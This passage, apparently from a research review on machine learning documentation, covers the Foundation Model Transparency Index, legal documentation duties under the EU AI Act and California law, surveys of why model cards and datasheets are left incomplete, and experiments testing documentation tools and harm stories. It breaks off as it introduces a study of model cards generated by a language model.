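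Companies often know more than they publish. In 2024, companies were asked to report on 100 items of information for the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly scoring of large developers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that each company disclosed previously unpublished information about 16.6 of these items on average. The companies must have had this information or been able to get it, but their product teams may not have had it in a document they could consult, because somebody may have assembled it only in response to the request.

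Public documentation can also make a company's internal documentation look more complete than it is. A company may publish a polished card for its best-known model and keep no records for hundreds of smaller ones. At the financial company where thousands of teams were building models, readers could have learned almost nothing about the other models' documentation from one excellent public card. To measure internal documentation, researchers would need a random sample of a company's models, including the abandoned ones, and permission to read whatever its teams had written.

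### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a large model, such as the one behind a chatbot, that people can adapt to many uses. The index scores the companies that make these models on what they disclose, with one point for each of 100 indicators. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including tests of its abilities and risks, and 36 concern its use after release.

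The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven sent reports on their main model. The researchers compiled reports for another six from public sources, with help from an AI agent. Two people independently scored each indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then correct or add to the information, and these changes raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

The 13 companies averaged 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the subjects the companies disclosed least about. For example, only IBM named the sources of the data it had licensed.

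Companies disclosed more about their models' abilities than about their risks. Twelve of the 13 published tests of their model's abilities, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Only three published evidence that their safeguards worked. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Wan and colleagues note that many of these companies publish a model card or technical report but omit such basic facts.

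The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68, while the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30. This gives some support to Arnold and colleagues' expectation that customers would come to prefer suppliers that publish documentation. A business that builds on a model takes on some of its risks and has good reason to ask questions about it. But four companies are a small group, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39.

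The scores also depend on how much effort a company makes for the index. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the others averaged 25. A company can earn points by revealing facts in its own report that no outside researcher could have found, but companies that refuse to write one may be more secretive anyway.

A different method can give a very different result. Mamirov and colleagues had three language models score documentation that a search engine found online, and they place xAI among the best companies, at about 80%. They give 45% of the marks to safety tests and critical risks, whereas the index gives 34% to data, computing power and other inputs, on which xAI disclosed almost nothing. They also assessed a newer generation of models. Automatic scoring may explain some of the gap too. Wan and colleagues found that their agent often discovered things the human researchers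 had missed, but it also returned material that only looked relevant, and only an expert could tell the difference.

### How far transparency fell

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index also reports that transparency declined in 2025. But the 17-point fall exaggerates the change, because the organisers scored different companies and rewrote most of the indicators. Four companies were new in 2025, including the two with the lowest scores.

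Nine companies took part in both 2024 and 2025, and six of those had also taken part in 2023.

| Company | 2023 score | 2025 score | Change from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Not scored | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | Not scored | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 66 | Fell by less than 10 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | 12 | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 35 | −14 |
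| Meta | 54 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | Not scored | 18 | −37 |

The nine companies averaged about 49 in 2025, five or six points lower than in 2024. Seven companies' scores fell and two rose. The six companies in all three editions averaged 43, lower than in 2024 but seven points higher than in 2023.

Harder questions may explain some of the remaining fall. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from old ones and nine were unchanged. In 2024, a company could earn a point with a vague description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. Anthropic and Mistral also stopped writing their own reports, which may have lowered their scores.

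Several companies disclosed less in 2025 than in earlier years. In 2024, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data, but neither company repeated its disclosure in 2025. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. Wan and colleagues give several such examples but no average for the nine unchanged indicators, which would be the fairest comparison. The December 2025 edition is the latest on the index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

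### Documentation required by law

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required documentation from the makers of general-purpose AI models, roughly its term for foundation models. Chae and colleagues summarise the main duty as giving information and documentation to any company that plans to build the model into its own system. If the lender built a customer-service chatbot on another firm's model, it could ask for these documents.

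Makers can meet this duty by following a code of practice or by another route. The code includes a Model Documentation Form, similar to a model card, which covers the model's training data, abilities, limits and intended use. When Wan and colleagues wrote in December 2025, seven of the 13 companies they studied had signed the whole code, xAI had signed part of it, and the other five, including Meta and DeepSeek, had not signed.

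The act makes an exception for models under a free and open-source licence, unless they pose what it calls systemic risk, which it presumes when training takes more than 10^25 calculations. To qualify, a maker must publish the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use. Chae and colleagues note that a model card will often be enough for this. A fairly basic card may therefore help a company avoid a more demanding duty.

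Most of this documentation goes to business customers, and the code only encourages companies to publish it. The main thing makers must publish is a summary of the training data, whether or not they have signed the code. Because training data has been one of the lowest-scoring areas in the index every year, Wan and colleagues expect these summaries to raise scores in the next edition.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A developer counts as large if it has annual revenue of more than $500 million and has trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. According to Chae and colleagues, only a few known models have passed that threshold or are likely to, and their developers do not release them for download.

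There is little evidence yet on whether companies comply. Penalties under the AI Act were due to begin on 2 August 2026, months after Wan and colleagues had finished scoring. Signatories of the code scored 11.2 points higher than other companies in the 2025 index, but the code came out midway through the scoring, so it probably did not cause the difference. One of the index's leaders, Rishi Bommasani, also helped write the code. Wan and colleagues saw one sign of the code's influence when Google added harmful manipulation, a risk named in the code, to its safety framework. Outsiders will be able to check whether a company has published a training-data summary, but they cannot count forms that go only to customers.

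Companies have a mixed record on voluntary promises. Wan and colleagues cite a study of 16 companies that had promised the White House they would protect their models from theft. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they did so. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies described their protections, some for the first time because they were asked to for the index.

### Model cards for people who build on open models

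In August 2026, Chae and colleagues argued that current model cards give too little help to people who build on open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Unlike the maker of a closed model, the maker of an open-weight model usually cannot monitor how people use it or block some of them, so the documents that come with the download matter more.

One of the two main faults they identify in the cards is that safety sections rely on general warnings, such as that a model may produce harmful content, without explaining what the developer tested or when the safeguards failed. If the lender's chatbot used a model with such a card, the lender would know that something could go wrong but not how often or after what kind of question.

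The other fault is missing information about where a model's behaviour came from. Developers often train a model on answers written by another model, or have another model judge its answers. The new model may then copy the older one's biases or its refusals of certain requests. A developer trying to find out why the chatbot refuses to discuss debt might search the chatbot's instructions for weeks when the cause is an older model that isn't listed in the card.

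Chae and colleagues argue that better cards would not be enough, because a card is only a source of information and cannot restrict how people use a model. They want each model to have a card, an acceptable use policy and a licence that agree with one another. These often conflict. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the top 500, but the models' cards do not mention it. Most Qwen models also come with the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives users broad rights and leaves little legal room for usage restrictions.

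Their proposed "safety card" records which other models influenced the documented model and whether people or software judged its answers in training. It also records how the model responds to a harmful request when the user makes it directly, rephrases it, presents it as fiction or builds up to it over several messages. They have also drafted a version of the Apache licence that includes a use policy.

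Critics of compulsory disclosure say that nutrition labels and privacy notices cost a lot and often fail to inform anyone. Chae and colleagues reply that model cards have readers with more expertise. Many developers do have that expertise, but anyone can download an open-weight model. Chae and colleagues also warn against overloading readers, yet their template has eight numbered sections after the introduction and dozens of boxes to tick.

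They respond to the objection that developers will describe their own models too favourably by arguing that it is harder to be selective when the card, policy and licence have to agree. This is not very convincing, since the same company would write all three. Their other suggestions, outside audits and checks by the hosting site, would protect readers better.

The complaint about vague safety sections is well supported: Mamirov and colleagues found the same problem, and few companies in the index published proper risk tests. There is much less evidence that the proposed template would help. Chae and colleagues counted words and licences, but they did not ask developers what they needed or test whether the template helped anyone, and they leave measuring its effects to future research. The template also covers less on fairness than the original model card did. It has fields for whether the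 developer tested for demographic bias and for the main findings, but none specifically for error rates for each group.

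## Why documentation is left incomplete

Researchers have to ask the people who write the documents why sections are left empty. The author may have had no time, not known the answer or preferred not to give it, and counting empty sections cannot show which.

### A survey of publishers and users

Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in software on GitHub. They found 90,351 accounts that had published language models, but public email addresses for only 5,981 of them. In April and May 2026 they invited 592 publishers at random and another 105 who had been active in the previous six months, and they recruited users in a similar way. About 7% of the invited publishers and 5% of the users responded. Nearly half of the emails went unopened, and only about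 one in eight publishers who opened theirs took part.

Only 22.0% of the publishers said they provided complete documentation for 81% to 100% of their models, and 54.0% said they did so for at least 41%. The true figures may be lower, since people who care about documentation were probably more likely to answer. Publishers also judged for themselves what "complete" meant, so some may have counted a model card as complete even if it had no error rates for separate groups.

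The survey then asked how often various barriers prevented complete documentation.

| Barrier | Always or often | Rarely or never |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure or deadlines | 64.1% | 17.9% |
| Technical complexity of recording every detail | 38.5% | 38.4% |
| No clear standard for what to include | 28.2% | 41.0% |
| Little demand for detailed documentation | 28.2% | 59.0% |
| Uncertainty about what is safe or appropriate to disclose | 17.9% | 66.6% |
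| Documentation feels unnecessary for the model | 15.4% | 43.6% |
| Competitive concerns | 12.8% | 82.0% |

These percentages fit 39 respondents rather than 50, so 64.1% is 25 people and 12.8% is five. Even in a random sample of that size, the figure for time pressure could be off by 15 percentage points. Four of the five people with competitive concerns said these always got in the way, so secrecy may be a rare problem that is serious for those who have it.

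Some publishers lacked the information to write complete documentation, however much time they had. Many models are adapted from older ones, and 40.0% of publishers said that missing documentation for the original model made it hard to trace a model's origins. One said, "we often don't even know what is in the base models".

### Information in unexpected places

Ajibode and colleagues also asked publishers where they put 20 types of information and users where they expected to find it. The two groups' answers differed significantly for 16 of the 20 types. For example, 67.5% of publishers put training settings in the README, the page of text that introduces a project, while 42.0% of users expected them in a configuration file, which software can read directly. A user who wants to repeat the training may therefore have to copy the settings by hand.

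Some of the disagreement may be about terminology. For test results, 65.0% of publishers chose the README and 37.7% of users chose the model card. But on Hugging Face the model card is the README file, so a publisher and a user who gave different answers could have meant the same page. Users also disagreed among themselves. In each of these examples, fewer than half of users gave the most common answer, so moving the information would not have satisfied everyone.

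When information is missing, users search the model's GitHub page, research papers and online discussions, or run their own small tests. If they are still unsure, many switch to another model. One user avoided poorly documented models "for production-like reuse" and treated them only as experiments.

Of the users who answered a question about choosing a model, 40% found the choice easy and only 8.6% found it hard. Ajibode and colleagues attribute the 40% to effective workarounds, but the survey did not test this, and some of these users may have chosen well-documented models. Some documentation gaps are also harder to work around than others. An engineer can measure a model's speed in an afternoon, but no small test will show whether the people in the training data consented.

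### Data documentation at one large company

Inside a company, the person who needs information about a dataset may sit a few desks away from the person who has it. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (Heger, Marquis and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of 14 people on four teams at a large technology company in the summer of 2020. The researchers interviewed each participant twice. Between the interviews, they asked participants to fill in a 15-page form about a dataset they had recently worked with. The form contained all 51 questions from datasheets for datasets.

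The researchers analysed 11 completed forms, and only one had detailed answers throughout. Participants often answered the first part of a question and ignored the request to explain. When they didn't know something, they tended to leave the answer blank or write that they were unsure, and only one participant asked a colleague to confirm an answer.

Practitioners' information about datasets was spread across wikis, slides, newsletters, emails and code. Several data scientists considered the code the best documentation because separate documents go out of date. Code shows how a team processed its data, but seldom why the team collected the data or who is missing from it. One team had started writing short datasheets after somebody developed a model from a dataset whose origin nobody had recorded. A team member said the data was very useful but "useless just because there was no documentation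 on it".

Participants mostly wrote documentation for themselves. They wanted the minimum needed to decide whether the company's privacy rules allowed them to use a dataset. They paid much less attention to whether they should use it and what might go wrong if they did. When asked whether there were tasks for which nobody should use the dataset, five participants answered with some version of "no", and others listed only uses that policies or regulations ruled out. One objected to speculating about harm when the job was to document approved uses.

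Heger and colleagues were struck that participants did not connect the questions with responsible AI (RAI) until an interviewer prompted them, sometimes more than once. One of them had even trained to be a team's RAI contact. The form probably contributed to this, because it included questions about demographic groups without an explanation that a badly represented group may suffer more errors. By contrast, participants needed to settle questions of permission before they could start work. Heger and colleagues recommend linking each question to a possible harm and to an action the team can take. For instance, a team whose dataset identifies demographic groups would see instructions for comparing a model's errors across them.

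The exercise may make datasheets look worse than they are. Participants received every question at once, in a Word document, with no guidance on when to answer each one, whereas Gebru and colleagues wanted teams to adapt the list and read it before collecting data. The participants were also unpaid volunteers answering for a study, and Heger and colleagues say their work is not an evaluation of datasheets. Still, a busy team given a compulsory form just before a launch might treat it much as the participants did.

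### Who pays and who benefits

One of Heger and colleagues' participants gave a blunt explanation: "My job is to ship stuff. Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork."

Suppose a data scientist at the lender needs six hours to write a good model card, and over the next two years the card saves five colleagues four hours each. The lender gains 14 hours overall, but the data scientist loses six and may have moved to another job before anyone reads the card. "Time pressure" partly describes this problem, because people with too little time drop the tasks that matter least to their own managers. Given a free afternoon, the data scientist might improve the model instead of writing the card.

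*Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation* (Chang and Custis, 2022) reports interviews with 24 practitioners at large technology companies, AI platform companies and consultancies. Some engineers and developers preferred technical projects because documentation did not affect their evaluations or promotions. A person in charge of documentation at a large company said practitioners got very little benefit from model cards because they already had the information in their heads. A startup founder called documentation a "luxury". All the interviewees worked on documentation in some way, so the study leaves out people who ignore it completely.

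Authors benefit from documentation when their readers are colleagues. A participant in Heger and colleagues' study described its purpose as "Keep me out of trouble and keep me from being interrupted." But the same person complained that most people glanced at the team's wiki and then arranged a meeting to ask their questions anyway, which leaves an author spending time on both the document and the meeting.

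Users who find a poor model card on Hugging Face often search elsewhere or choose another model, and the publisher may never get a question or learn why they left. This could be one reason 28.2% of publishers often saw little demand for detailed documentation, although 31.6% of users named incomplete or unclear documentation among their three main concerns.

Expecting others to use a dataset does not ensure that data scientists document it fully. In a survey of data scientists that Heger and colleagues cite, about 60% expected others to reuse their datasets, but between a quarter and a third did not even label the columns.

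### What different readers know about

Public demand could give companies a stronger reason to write model cards and system cards, but most users in one survey did not know about them. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 policymakers between October 2025 and April 2026. Only 32% of users were aware of model cards, compared with 76% of builders and 70% of policymakers. For system cards, the figures were 29%, 73% and 68%. Users who knew about system cards also rated them less useful than builders did.

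Users, builders and policymakers all rated 13 kinds of transparency, such as sources for an answer or information about training data, as about equally important. Among those who gave a definite answer, users said on average that 47% of these features were available in an AI tool they used, compared with 65% for builders and 60% for policymakers. Only 28% of users felt that current practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers.

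Smith, Chopra and colleagues see this as a sign of power, since technical people design transparency tools that suit other technical people. That fits the results, but the survey measured what people believed was available, not what companies had published. The calculation left out 97 of the 400 respondents because they could not say whether the tool they had in mind had public documentation. The groups may also have been thinking of different tools. The researchers recruited many of the policymakers through their own contacts, so the figures for that group are weak evidence about policymakers in general.

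Users wanted some of what a model card contains. For a low-stakes task, 12% of those surveyed chose limits on what the system should be used for as one of the three most useful features. For a question about health, 44% did. Intended use and its limits have been part of the model card since the original proposal, but most users would not know to look there. A company that wants to warn them would do better to put the warning next to the chatbot's answer as well as in the card that developers read.

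### Ownership and upkeep

Even someone willing to write documentation may know only part of what it should contain. In Heger and colleagues' study, people who used finished datasets often didn't know how others had collected the data, while people closer to the collection struggled with questions about labelling. One participant was unsure whether finding out was part of the job. Mamirov and colleagues describe a similar split in the companies that make AI models, where engineers concentrate on performance, safety teams on risk, and communications staff on what the public hears. They offer this as an explanation for why documentation varies so much, but they did not interview the teams.

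At the lender, the data scientists know the error rates, the lawyers know which uses are allowed, and the head of consumer lending knows whether staff really review the rejections. If nobody is responsible for the card, each can reasonably assume someone else will finish it. Deng and colleagues list unclear ownership among the problems that recent studies still report, even though designated professionals now do more of the work.

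Documentation is also left incomplete because people leave. Chang and Custis heard that tracking down the former owners of models was especially difficult at large companies trying to document old systems. A consultant described a developer who had left with knowledge of a model that nobody else had. In another case, colleagues found it hard to update the document for a model because the model had changed many times within a few months and its owner had then left the company.

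Frequent updates multiply the time documentation takes. If the lender retrained its model every month and spent six hours on the card each time, it would need 72 hours a year, nearly two working weeks for one model. If it didn't update the card, the figure of 21% wrongful rejections would soon describe a model no longer in use. Datasets change too. Heger and colleagues had asked for people who worked with fixed datasets, but ten of the 14 participants chose ones that were continually growing. One participant wondered how to answer a question about the collection period, since the company had been collecting the data since it was founded.

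Many participants therefore wanted software to fill in the answers. This makes sense for version numbers, dates and test results, which software can copy more reliably than an engineer. Heger and colleagues support automating such details but want people to keep answering the questions that require thought, such as which uses could cause harm. Other researchers have built tools that prompt authors while they work, which can help someone who forgot a section but does not give them more time to write it.

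### Legal and commercial caution

Companies that sell AI have more to lose from being candid than most people who give models away. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined a form that US state and local governments use when buying AI. The GovAI Coalition, a group of these governments, based the form's 23 open-ended questions for suppliers on the idea of IBM's FactSheets. The researchers interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from the public sector, and read 39 completed forms.

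Governments wanted the forms to help them assess risks, but suppliers often saw them as marketing or as an obligation that carried little risk. Many answers lacked the detail on design and testing that a buyer would need. Suppliers were reluctant to share more because of legal risk, competition and uncertainty about how readers would interpret their answers. The coalition also keeps a public register of the forms, so competitors may see any weakness that a supplier admits to a city.

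Suppliers have an incentive to complete the form but keep their answers vague. In practice, they have to submit it to join the coalition or sell to its members. The coalition mainly checks that the form is complete, not that the answers are accurate or technically sound, so a supplier can pass with a paragraph of advertising.

Kuehnert and colleagues still find the form useful for starting a conversation, in which a supplier may reveal more as the two sides come to trust each other. They recommend stating the purpose of such documents more clearly, writing for different audiences and adding other checks, such as independent evaluation. A private version for buyers would remove some of the commercial risk, but residents would be unable to read what their city had learned about a system that affects them.

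Caution can also be a reason to write things down. One engineer in Heger and colleagues' study hoped that datasheets would make people less afraid of working with data, because they could check what was allowed instead of risking a disciplinary hearing. But a lawyer might see the lender's card as a risk, because a written record that the model wrongly rejects 26% of reliable women under 30 could become evidence in court. Leaving the figure out would not help those women and would make the problem harder for the next data scientist to find.

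### When documentation counts at work

Deng and colleagues report that producing high-quality documentation for continuous model evaluation has become a key performance indicator for some practitioners, a measure their employers use to judge their work. They say this has motivated people to keep up this laborious work. Their evidence comes from two studies that mainly examine other subjects, namely how practitioners learn responsible AI on the job and how outside experts can be involved in correcting biased data. Deng and colleagues do not say how many practitioners have such targets or whether those who do produce better documentation than others.

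Companies can also reward documentation without changing anyone's annual review. Some of the organisations in Chang and Custis's study required it before a launch or listed it as a task in the project plan. An engineer whose team listed documentation tasks said completing them was a reward in itself. Participants in Heger and colleagues' study would have been more willing to write documentation if doing so had sped up approvals.

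Whether any of these arrangements works depends on who judges the documentation. If a manager checks only that the card exists, employees will learn how little they need to write. One participant who filled in the datasheet form had already concluded that a "minimal amount of information" would probably be enough. A better example is a team in which business analysts wrote requirements, developers built software to meet them, and testers checked it. The analysts had to document their work well because the next person would not otherwise understand it. Chang and Custis heard about this from one participant and did not compare the team's documents with any others.

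Mamirov and colleagues argue that companies would document more carefully if outsiders measured and publicly compared the results. The Foundation Model Transparency Index already does this, yet most companies that took part in both 2024 and 2025 scored lower in 2025. Public comparison may have prevented a larger fall, but it is evidently a weak incentive for a company that has decided to keep something secret.

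### From open-model publishers to company teams

The finding about time pressure probably also applies to company teams. Heger and colleagues and Chang and Custis heard similar complaints from employees. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of 45 practitioners at 28 organisations in which documentation was one of the biggest challenges in putting machine learning into use. Some of the publishers studied by Ajibode and colleagues also have coworkers to document for. One wanted clearer model names to "stop bugging my coworkers" about where they had stored the latest version.

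The low figure for competitive concerns is much less likely to apply. People who publish a model have already decided to let rivals download it, so the survey leaves out companies that keep their models secret because of competition. The suppliers in Kuehnert and colleagues' study, who were selling products, did worry about competitors. Competition should matter less for a document that stays inside a company, although the fear of lawsuits may remain.

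Ajibode and colleagues warn that companies have different rules, tools and legal pressures. A company can appoint an owner for each model card, set aside hours for writing it and refuse to launch the model without it, but nobody can require this of a volunteer on Hugging Face. Company teams may also have more cards to keep up to date. In the survey, 64.0% of publishers released between one and five models a year, while a large company may have thousands of models in use and retrain some of them every week.

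## Experiments on documentation and harm-finding

More documentation is worth the effort only if it changes what people notice or do. A few researchers have tested whether it does by giving some people a document, a tool or a set of stories and comparing them with people who got a plainer version or nothing.

### A tool that prompts authors

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, first checked what existing documentation contained. They collected 50 model cards from Hugging Face, 24 from the code-sharing site GitHub and 28 from companies, plus 30 GitHub documents that did not use the term "model card" for comparison. They then turned the original model card proposal into 22 yes-or-no questions. For 18 of these, fewer than half of the 132 documents had the information. Only 32% covered uses to avoid, 35% had anything about ethics or bias,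 and fewer than 10% had any measurements to support what they said about ethics.

Hugging Face labels every model's introductory page a "model card", but the label seems to achieve little. These pages had about as much of the recommended information as the GitHub documents without the label. Companies, and GitHub authors who had chosen the format themselves, covered more, though often thinly. In its ethics section, one company said little more than that it had tried to avoid bias by leaving demographic data out of the model. Nvidia's card for a model that detects people was much more useful because it listed conditions in which the model may fail, such as dark photographs or people who are more than 20% hidden.

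Bhat and colleagues then built DocML, an add-on for JupyterLab, a program in which data scientists keep code, results and notes on one page. DocML shows the model card headings in a panel next to the code. Pointing at a heading brings up a description of what belongs there, and links lead to good examples. Anyone who exports a card with empty sections gets a reminder. Authors can also link a section to the code it describes, which makes the section easier to check when the model changes.

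Sixteen people who had shared at least one model took part in an online test, and the researchers randomly chose eight of them to use DocML. Everyone received the same code and the same model card, which lacked most sections and contradicted the code in three places that participants did not know about. They had about 20 minutes to choose between two models and improve the card, and another 20 to build a new model and document it.

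Three of the eight people with DocML wrote something about ethics, while none of the eight without it did. Two of the three recorded that the model used race and ethnicity. The third named the sensitive features and discussed how the model might affect two groups.

This is weak evidence. If three of the 16 participants would have written about ethics with any software, the chance that all three would be in the DocML group was 8/16 × 7/15 × 6/14, or 10%. A technical fault also kept one of the three from using DocML until the end of the last task. DocML didn't help people find the contradictions either. The group with it corrected nine out of a possible 24, and the group without it corrected ten.

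DocML did seem to help with upkeep. When improving the existing card, six of the eight people with DocML kept the card consistent with their notes in the code, compared with two of the eight without it. That consistency would matter to a team that retrains its model every month.

Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their laboratory was a poor place to test reminders, because they had just told all 16 participants about model cards. Reminders could have a larger effect at work, where people forget, or a smaller one, because people who have written many cards may stop reading the prompts.

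### What a datasheet helps engineers notice

The DocML study tested writing documentation, whereas Boyd's doctoral dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020), examined whether reading a datasheet helps engineers who are about to use someone else's data. Boyd also published the experiment as a separate paper in 2021.

Boyd gave machine-learning engineers a problem to solve and unfamiliar training data for facial recognition, and asked them to think aloud as they worked. Some also had a datasheet of about 13 pages. Boyd listened for three activities: recognition, or noticing a possible ethical problem; particularisation, or working out exactly what the problem is and what the options are; and judgement, or deciding what to do.

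Engineers with the datasheet noticed ethical problems earlier and more often than those without it. They also relied on it heavily to work out what a problem involved. Boyd's summary of the results lists no similar benefit for judgement.

The result fits the purpose of datasheets well, but it applies to engineers who have a long, completed datasheet and time to read it. Few datasets come with one like that, and a busy engineer may not open it. Thinking aloud probably made both groups more careful than they would be at work. Many engineers have also already heard about bias in facial recognition, so a datasheet might help less, or more, with other data, such as readings from lift sensors.

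Boyd's readers also behaved differently from the practitioners Heger and colleagues studied, who wrote answers to datasheet questions and mostly did not connect them with responsible AI (RAI) until an interviewer prompted them. Perhaps people see problems more easily in someone else's data. Or a completed answer may give readers the revealing fact, such as where the photographs came from, while an author facing a blank question has to realise that the fact matters. If so, datasheets may help their readers more than their authors. Nobody has compared the two roles directly.

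### New cards for 42 models

Publishers would have a selfish reason to write good model cards if cards attracted users. Liang and colleagues tested whether they do by adding cards to models that lacked them and tracking downloads.

A Hugging Face employee who co-wrote the paper wrote detailed cards for 42 of the site's 5,000 most downloaded models. These models dated from 2021 or 2022 and had either no card or one of at most 100 words. Each new card took about 40 minutes to write and was about 600 words long. The team uploaded 26 cards in the week of 7 November 2022 and the other 16 a week later, then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after.

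Downloads across the whole site can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to cards, so the team also followed 92 similar models that got no new card. They divided each model's downloads by its own earlier average, so that a few very popular models would not dominate the result. They then used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in models with new cards) − (change in models without new cards)

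Downloads of the 26 models rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% for the comparison models, so the estimated effect was close to zero (−0.2 percentage points). Downloads of the 16 models uploaded a week later rose by 29.0% (95% interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads of the comparison models did not clearly change.

The experiment is a reasonable first attempt, but its two batches gave different results. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. But Thanksgiving fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both uploads, and it should have affected the comparison models too. The smaller batch had only 16 models, so a few that became popular for other reasons could account for much of the rise. The team picked the comparison models at random from those that met the same conditions, but does not report randomly choosing which models would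 get a card.

Even a clear rise in downloads would not show that people were using models more safely. Suppose a model has 1,000 downloads a week, 100 of them by people who plan to use it for something it does badly, and a new card raises the total to 1,290. With that same total, the card could have done good by warning people and cutting the unsuitable downloads to 50, or done harm by making the model look so trustworthy that they rose to 200.

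A good card could even reduce downloads. If the lender in the earlier example wanted a model to sort loan applications, and read on a card that nobody had tested the model on financial decisions, the lender should look for another model. To measure whether cards help people choose well, researchers would have to ask users what they needed a model for and check whether the one they picked was suitable.

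### Stories of harm

Documentation is only one way to get people to think about harm. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* draws on observations of data scientists dismissing RAI in meetings to consider whether a good story would hold their attention better than a form.

In one of their examples, which a language model invented, David is the only employee who uses a building's accessible lift. His company installs software that schedules repairs according to how busy each lift is, so David's lift keeps going to the back of the queue. It breaks down during the annual shareholder meeting and traps him for hours. The researchers call such stories "sticky", meaning concrete, severe, surprising, varied and relevant to the reader's own work.

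Their software starts from a description of the reader's project. A language model lists the people the project could affect, including some the team would probably overlook, and drafts a story for each combination of person and type of harm. It then rewrites the drafts to make them less predictable and more concrete, and picks the two with the worst consequences. For comparison, the researchers produced ordinary stories of similar length by simply asking a language model for examples of harm.

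The language model that had written both the sticky and the ordinary stories also rated 120 of each. It rated all the sticky stories as concrete, compared with 2% of the ordinary ones, and 78% as surprising, compared with 35%. But it rated fewer of the sticky stories as relevant, 89% compared with 98%. The researchers note that some sticky stories were too dramatic to relate to.

Twenty-nine practitioners then tried the stories. To avoid attracting only people who already cared about RAI, the researchers advertised a study about evaluating machine learning and screened out people with a high interest in RAI, but five champions still took part. Each participant completed two parts of Microsoft's RAI impact assessment for a project of their own. One part covered the unfair allocation of resources and opportunities, and the other covered output that stereotypes, demeans or ignores people. Everyone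 did one part without stories, then the other with either ordinary or sticky stories.

| Average per person | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the part without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on the part with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Kinds of harm found without stories | 1.23 | 0.81 |
| New kinds of harm found with stories | 0.31 | 1.38 |
| Kinds of harm found in total | 1.54 | 2.19 |

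People with sticky stories spent twice as long as people with ordinary ones. The paper's introduction describes the difference as "10 times more", but only the increase over the earlier part differed by a factor that large (11.2 minutes against 0.8, or 14 times). People with sticky stories also found about four and a half times as many new kinds of harm, partly because they had found fewer to begin with and had more left to find. Over both parts, they found about 40% more. The difference remained clear when the researchers allowed for people's earlier results.

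The time participants spent includes reading. They could ask for up to three more stories, and one person spent 31 minutes on five. But their comments as they worked suggest that they were also thinking. One participant, who worked on software that writes code, began by saying of responsible AI, "I don't really believe in it", and listed no harms. After reading the sticky stories, they accepted that the software might work less well for programmers who do not write in English. People with ordinary stories tended to skim them. The few champions engaged with the task whichever kind they read.

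Any comparison between having stories and having none is unreliable because the stories always came in the later part, when people might have done better simply from practice. Practice cannot explain the difference between the two kinds of story, since both groups had the same amount. A bigger weakness is that a longer list of harms is not necessarily better. The software selects stories for surprise and severity, whereas the hazard analysis described earlier also rates how likely each harm is. After reading about a spectacular but rare failure, the lender's team might spend its only free afternoon on that, while its model continues to wrongly reject a fifth of reliable borrowers under 30.

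### Would the stories change a product?

Two months later, the researchers emailed 25 of the participants to ask what they had done since, and nine replied. The six who had read sticky stories all described changes to their work, such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection or having experts review data quality. None of the three who had read ordinary stories had made a specific change, though one had passed ideas from the session to the company's responsible-AI team.

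The replies are encouraging but weak evidence, because nobody checked them and people who had done nothing had less reason to answer. The changes also vary in value. One team updated its terms and conditions to describe its safeguards, which may protect the company more than the people who use its product.

A data scientist or a small team could plausibly make most of the changes without much permission. One participant planned to filter harmful comments out of training data with a simple rule, and thought this would be "pretty painless to deploy". A filter may well be enough if the problem is a few abusive comments, but someone more senior has to agree to the fix if the cause is the choice of what to predict or a launch date that leaves no time to collect better data. Inability to imagine harm was not the obstacle for the applied scientist who was told three months before a launch that the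 findings would not matter.

Stories could still help persuade senior people. RAI practitioners already use other companies' failures this way, and a sticky story could supply an example where no real one exists. But a product manager who wants to keep a launch date can easily call an invented story far-fetched, and the researchers tested the stories only on people describing their own projects, with no launch at stake. Showing the stories to the person who approves the release would be a fairer test.

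### Model cards written by language models

Publishers of open models mention time pressure more often than any other barrier, so having software write model cards is an obvious solution. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, tried this on 48 popular models from Hugging Face. They removed each existing card and gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the model's other files and any research paper about it. Gemini had to cite a source for every statement and write "Insufficient information" where it found nothing.

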